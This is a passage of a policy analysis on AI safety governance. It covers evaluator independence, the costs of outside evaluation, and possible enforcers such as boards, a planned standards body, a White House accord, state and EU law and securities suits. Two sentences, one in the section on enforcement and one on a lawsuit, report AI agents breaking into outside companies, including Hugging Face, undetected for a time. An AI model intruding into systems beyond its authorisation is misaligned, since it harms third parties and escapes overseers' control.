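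Evaluators cannot avoid these problems by waiting until launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". But evaluators who are present during training will make friends with developers and absorb some of their assumptions, and no reporting line can fully prevent that. Outside evaluators can bring a fresh view, which is one reason to add them. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, accepts that outsiders offer independence but says they cannot replace internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems. The point about knowledge is sound, although the Forum's members have an interest in that conclusion.

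### Should safety research leave the companies?

Some critics think that even the compromise gives AI companies too much. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do more harm than good. Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict these companies, makes several arguments:

- Looking serious about safety helps companies to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.
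- Methods for inspecting and controlling models also help companies to turn them into products.
- Research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
- Managers can move safety staff to other work, and those who refuse can lose their jobs.
- General safety methods will never catch up with systems that other engineers keep making more complex.

The argument about credibility is the most relevant to structural separation, because a well-designed barrier could make the credibility problem worse. A company with an impressive safety committee may persuade the public that it needs less regulation, even if the committee never stops anything. Nobody seems to have measured how much safety teams help companies in this way.

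The careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that working at these companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some people. Another commenter argued that if safety-minded people refuse the jobs, companies will hire people who care less about safety and will still advertise their commitment to it. The same commenter thought companies may find it harder to dismiss safety concerns from an ordinary engineer than from someone employed to raise them.

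Ellen answers that this argument considers one person at a time, and that if a whole community refused to work for the companies, its refusal would warn the public. That could be right, but it would require people who disagree about the companies to coordinate and give up high pay. Ellen also wants insiders to expose wrongdoing, which requires some people with a conscience to work at the companies.

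Universities, nonprofits and governments can't easily test a new training method on a company's most capable unreleased model. They would need access to the model, a great deal of computing power and engineers who know how to train it, and the companies have most of these resources. Universities and nonprofits can still study harms that companies would prefer to ignore, and they can freely examine models that anyone can download. Governments can hire evaluators without relying on a company's goodwill.

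Even testing a finished model can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that the team would have to buy information about serious unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test responsibly whether models can exploit them. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the model. Many university departments could not afford that, though governments could.

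Moving all safety research out of AI companies would therefore probably leave the newest models with worse safeguards, at least until outsiders had comparable resources. It makes more sense to move tests of released models, investigations of serious incidents and research on social harms, because these depend less on daily contact with developers and gain more from independence. Public money could also support outside research on methods that companies have little reason to fund.

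### What would count against each position

Much of this disagreement is factual. People differ on whether evaluators who work closely with developers find more problems, whether they soften their findings, how much safety teams improve a company's reputation, and whether outsiders can keep up with new models. Researchers could study all of these questions if companies gave them the records.

| Position | Observation that would count against it |
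|---|---|
| Keep all safety work with product development | Outsiders who see the same evidence repeatedly reach more worrying conclusions, and later events support them |
| Integrate the building of methods and separate the judging | Separated evaluators find serious problems later, or miss more of them, than evaluators inside development teams |
| Move safety research out of companies | Internal safety staff regularly stop or change launches, and outsiders cannot develop equally good methods for the newest models |

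The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI's new structure by whether the company would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it. OpenAI announced its September delay itself, so the structure passed. But the test doesn't cover cases where OpenAI should have paused and didn't, which are what critics of integration fear most.

Other disagreements are about values, so better evidence would not settle them. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI systems. Someone who gives more weight to the danger from those models will accept longer delays and more false alarms, even if they agree with Pachocki on the probabilities. People also disagree about complicity. A researcher may believe her work makes a model slightly safer and still refuse to help a company build something she thinks nobody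 should build. Some people would want a public body to decide how much risk is acceptable even if a company's own staff judged it perfectly, because the public would bear much of the harm.

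## Who would enforce the separation?

A company can remove any barrier it built voluntarily. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework just as its next model seemed to be reaching the highest risk level. No outside body could now stop most American AI companies from removing a rule that protected their evaluators. The European Union comes closest, because it has a rule about the independence of senior safety managers and can impose large fines.

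An effective enforcer would need to detect breaches and be able to punish them. It also matters who pays the enforcer and whether the company can change the rule.

The hardest part of enforcement is probably detecting violations. Hugging Face's own security team noticed when OpenAI's agents attacked the company, but a softened safety report has no outside victim to notice it. Even break-ins can go undetected. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic's models had entered three outside companies months before Anthropic discovered this in its own records.

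### Boards and trusts

Directors can see more than any outsider, and some can stop a release. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether directors use these powers. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

Some of these powers would be difficult to remove. Changing Anthropic's trust would require substantial agreement from several parties. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general includes the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases, so the company presumably can't withdraw that power without a dispute with the state. However, neither arrangement seems to determine whom evaluators report to or who sets their pay. Executives can change both without amending the company's governing documents, as OpenAI did with its reporting lines in July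 2026.

Shareholders can also sue directors for neglecting safety. In 2021 a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let Boeing's shareholders pursue a claim that its directors had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. The risk of such a suit gives directors a good reason to set up a safety committee, but directors who make a genuine effort to oversee safety will usually win, even if executives gave them softened reports.

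### An industry regulator modelled on FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body in July 2026 (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

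Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards authority for frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had not set out its enforcement powers. Reporting on the plan does not mention evaluators' reporting lines, pay or right to publish.

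The companies took FINRA, the regulator of American brokers, as their model. Almost every broker that deals with the public must join FINRA. Its staff inspect firms, demand records and bring disciplinary cases. It can fine a firm or ban a person from the industry. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

FINRA's members can weaken its independence because they pay its fees, hold some of the seats on its board and lobby it for looser rules, as SIFMA is doing over analysts' conflicts of interest. Government oversight and FINRA's size limit this influence. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing any one of them would usually have little effect on its budget. If three AI companies shared the cost of a new regulator equally, each could remove a third of its budget by leaving.

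The AI body would have voluntary membership and no government oversight. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, advised the president against the body altogether. A company that stayed out would face no penalty unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. If the body tried to block a member's launch, it might face antitrust claims, because rivals would be agreeing to keep a product off the market.

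The most useful job for a body funded by AI companies could be certifying auditors, since anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. But the body would then decide who may audit the companies that fund it.

Elon Musk suggested letting AI companies test one another's models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Rivals have the expertise to do this and little desire to flatter each other. But a rival might exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor, or overlook one in the hope that its own model will be treated leniently.

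### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
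2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The board committee is the most promising part. If executives softened an internal report, directors could compare it with the outside auditor's. But the accord does not protect the people who write the internal report. Koch notes that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees two days after signing the accord. The accord had no rule about such dismissals, whatever the reason for them.

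President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text mentions possible future laws and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) is more favourable and sees the accord as a path towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

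The accord also does not define "independent evaluator". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might even hire a firm that had helped design the controls being assessed. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but the missing definition is a real problem because it leaves critics with no standard for disputing OpenAI's claim that its embedded pilot fulfils the accord.

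A public promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has acted against companies that broke their published privacy promises, arguing that they had deceived customers. It could try the same with safety promises. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

### What state laws require

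California's SB 53, already in force, mainly requires transparency. A company with over $500 million in annual revenue that trains very large models must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its procedures. This is the closest the law comes to requiring independence, but a company could comply by writing that its evaluators report to the head of research. The framework must also explain how the company uses outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to hire any.

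Apart from its whistleblower provisions, SB 53 has no rules about safety staff's reporting lines or pay, and it gives them no right to publish. But it could make a protection legally enforceable if a company chose to adopt it. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that only a board committee could dismiss an evaluator, breaking that rule would break the law. California's attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

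But a company can rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes any important change and a justification within 30 days. A voluntary protection therefore has legal force only until the company removes it, though having to explain the removal publicly is some deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act leaves companies to decide whom evaluators answer to, how to pay them and what they may publish.

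Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will make Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. With access to internal records, these auditors could catch softened reports that an official reading a published framework would miss. But an audit can only check a company against some standard. If a company's rules have evaluators report to the head of research, an auditor can confirm that the company follows them without judging whether evaluators should report to someone else.

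The auditors will also need protection from commercial pressure, which American law already provides for in financial audits. Since 2002, a listed company's auditor has had to answer to a committee of independent directors, which sets the auditor's pay. The law also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and a public board inspects their work. No equivalent board inspects AI audits yet.

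### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage the most serious risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The code deals with internal independence more directly than the American state laws do. A company must assign at least one senior manager to support and monitor its management of serious risks, and that manager must not also be responsible for research or product development. A board or other independent body must oversee the work. The company must also provide enough staff, money and computing power. The code lists incentives and independence that encourage staff to assess risks without bias as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

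These rules would not separate most evaluators from commercial pressure. The ban on combined roles covers only a senior manager, so evaluators at lower levels could still report to a research leader. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety probably could not hold the monitoring role, but the company could assign that role to someone else without changing its reporting lines. The code does not forbid evaluators from owning shares, and the rules give employees no general right to publish.

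The code's main strength is the law behind it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties under the Act. It can also demand documents, test models and restrict their sale in Europe. A company may abandon the code, but it would then have to show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will treat a company whose safety manager is independent only on paper.

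### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would create licensed independent verification organisations. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, say these organisations would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Rubio-Licht writes that the bill would also require companies to let outside evaluators work inside their development process, and that OpenAI supports it.

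Licensing would give evaluators a reason to be strict, because the government could withdraw a lax evaluator's licence. But its advocates also want a market for verification, and if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, they may pick lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments sold by the banks that paid them.

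An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits than the usual auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. The factories with assigned auditors then polluted less. Because the experiment combined the new payment system with rechecks, we can't tell how much each contributed. An AI law could copy both, though an opinion about catastrophic risk would be much harder to recheck than a smoke reading.

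Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Companies would also need a duty to fix what the testers find. The bill has not become law and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked. Some members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws, which could remove rules that companies cannot change themselves.

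### Misleading investors

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 added more possible enforcers. If a listed company misleads shareholders about something important to their investment, the SEC can penalize it and shareholders can sue.

A company's risk of being sued over a safety statement depends on how specific the statement is. "We are committed to safety" is too vague to support most lawsuits. "Our evaluators report directly to the board, and executives cannot change their findings" is a factual claim, so if an executive had been editing the findings, investors could argue that the company had misled them.

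They would then have to meet one of two legal tests:

- **The prospectus.** People who bought shares covered by the prospectus can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them.
- **Later statements.** Under the general antifraud rule, investors must prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

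A case against Goldman Sachs shows how difficult the second kind of claim can be. The bank had told investors it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Shareholders sued in 2010, after the SEC accused the bank of misleading customers who bought a mortgage investment. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a group, largely because the bank's statements were too general to have supported its share price.

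More specific statements about safety can be expensive. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, without admitting wrongdoing, after the SEC accused it of misleading investors about the 737 MAX in statements made after the crashes.

Anthropic's prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. The warning makes it harder for an investor to claim that Anthropic hid the danger, but it would not excuse falsely stating that a particular safeguard was in place. The antifraud rule also covers private share sales, including OpenAI's, though private companies have to disclose much less.

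Securities law punishes deception, so a company could abolish its evaluators' protections and avoid liability by disclosing the change. It could also describe the protections vaguely from the start. Investors can sue only if they lose money, but weak safety testing might make a company more profitable for years.

Lawsuits may be more useful for the evidence they uncover. The documents about Merck's and Pfizer's trials came out this way. A class action over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI broke a California law against computer intrusion. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs could demand records showing who raised concerns about monitoring and how managers responded.

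### Which enforcers could deter a breach

The table compares how each enforcer would handle a company that interfered with its evaluators.

| Enforcer | Would it find out? | Could it punish the company? | Who pays it? | Could the company change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or trust | Yes, if staff can reach it | It can replace executives or, in some cases, stop a release | The company | Usually, for reporting lines and pay |
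| Planned standards body | Unclear | Unclear | Presumably its members | It could probably leave |
| White House accord | Only if an auditor or employee speaks up | No | No enforcer to pay | Yes |
| California and New York | Mainly through reports and whistleblowers | Yes, with small fines | Mostly public money | Yes, by revising its framework |
| Illinois's auditors | More likely, with good access to records | Only by reporting what they find | Probably the company | It cannot cancel the audit |
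| European Commission | Yes, if it asks for the right documents | Yes, with large fines | Public money | It can leave the code but not the Act |
| SEC and investors | Usually only after a scandal | Yes, if someone misled investors | Public money and private lawyers | Yes, by disclosing the change |

The size of a fine matters less if the company is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could avoid a delay costing $200 million by pressuring an evaluator to soften a finding, and has a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the fine *F* satisfies

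$$F > \frac{\$200\ \text{million}}{0.10} = \$2\ \text{billion}$$

California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about ten minutes of this company's revenue. Even the European maximum, which would be $1.5 billion, is too small. But if auditors raised the chance of getting caught to 50%, a fine of just over $400 million would be enough. An enforcer with moderate fines and good access to records may therefore achieve more than one with enormous fines and no access. Bad publicity would add to the penalty, as it did for Merrill Lynch when its share price fell.

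### What the banks suggest about AI

The twelve banks in the Global Settlement faced much stronger enforcement than any AI company does now. A court judgment bound them to the rules, and an outside monitor they could not freely dismiss reviewed their compliance. In 2010 the court refused to let their bankers and analysts talk without a chaperone, even though the SEC had agreed to the change. Bias fell sharply at these banks but stayed high at large banks that had only the industry-wide rules.

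Those industry-wide rules were stronger than the White House accord because the banks had to obey them and regulators could punish a breach. If compulsory rules did so little at large banks, voluntary ones at AI companies will probably do less. But the accord includes outside evaluators, which the bank rules did not, so this comparison may be slightly too pessimistic.

It is less clear that copying the settlement would work. The twelve banks changed after both a public disgrace and new rules, and nobody can tell how much of the change came from the rules. Bias in safety findings would also be harder to detect than bias in share ratings. Pfizer's integrity agreements did not keep the company out of further trouble.

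A government could impose similar terms on an AI company after a serious violation. In settling a case under SB 53, for example, California could demand that evaluators report to the board, that executives have no say in the evaluators' pay, and that an outside monitor check both. The company would also need the state's approval for any later change, so it could not repeal the protections on its own. But the protections would come only after something had gone wrong. A legislature could instead require them at every large developer before a disaster. It would have less evidence that they would work, because the banks that changed most did so after being caught.
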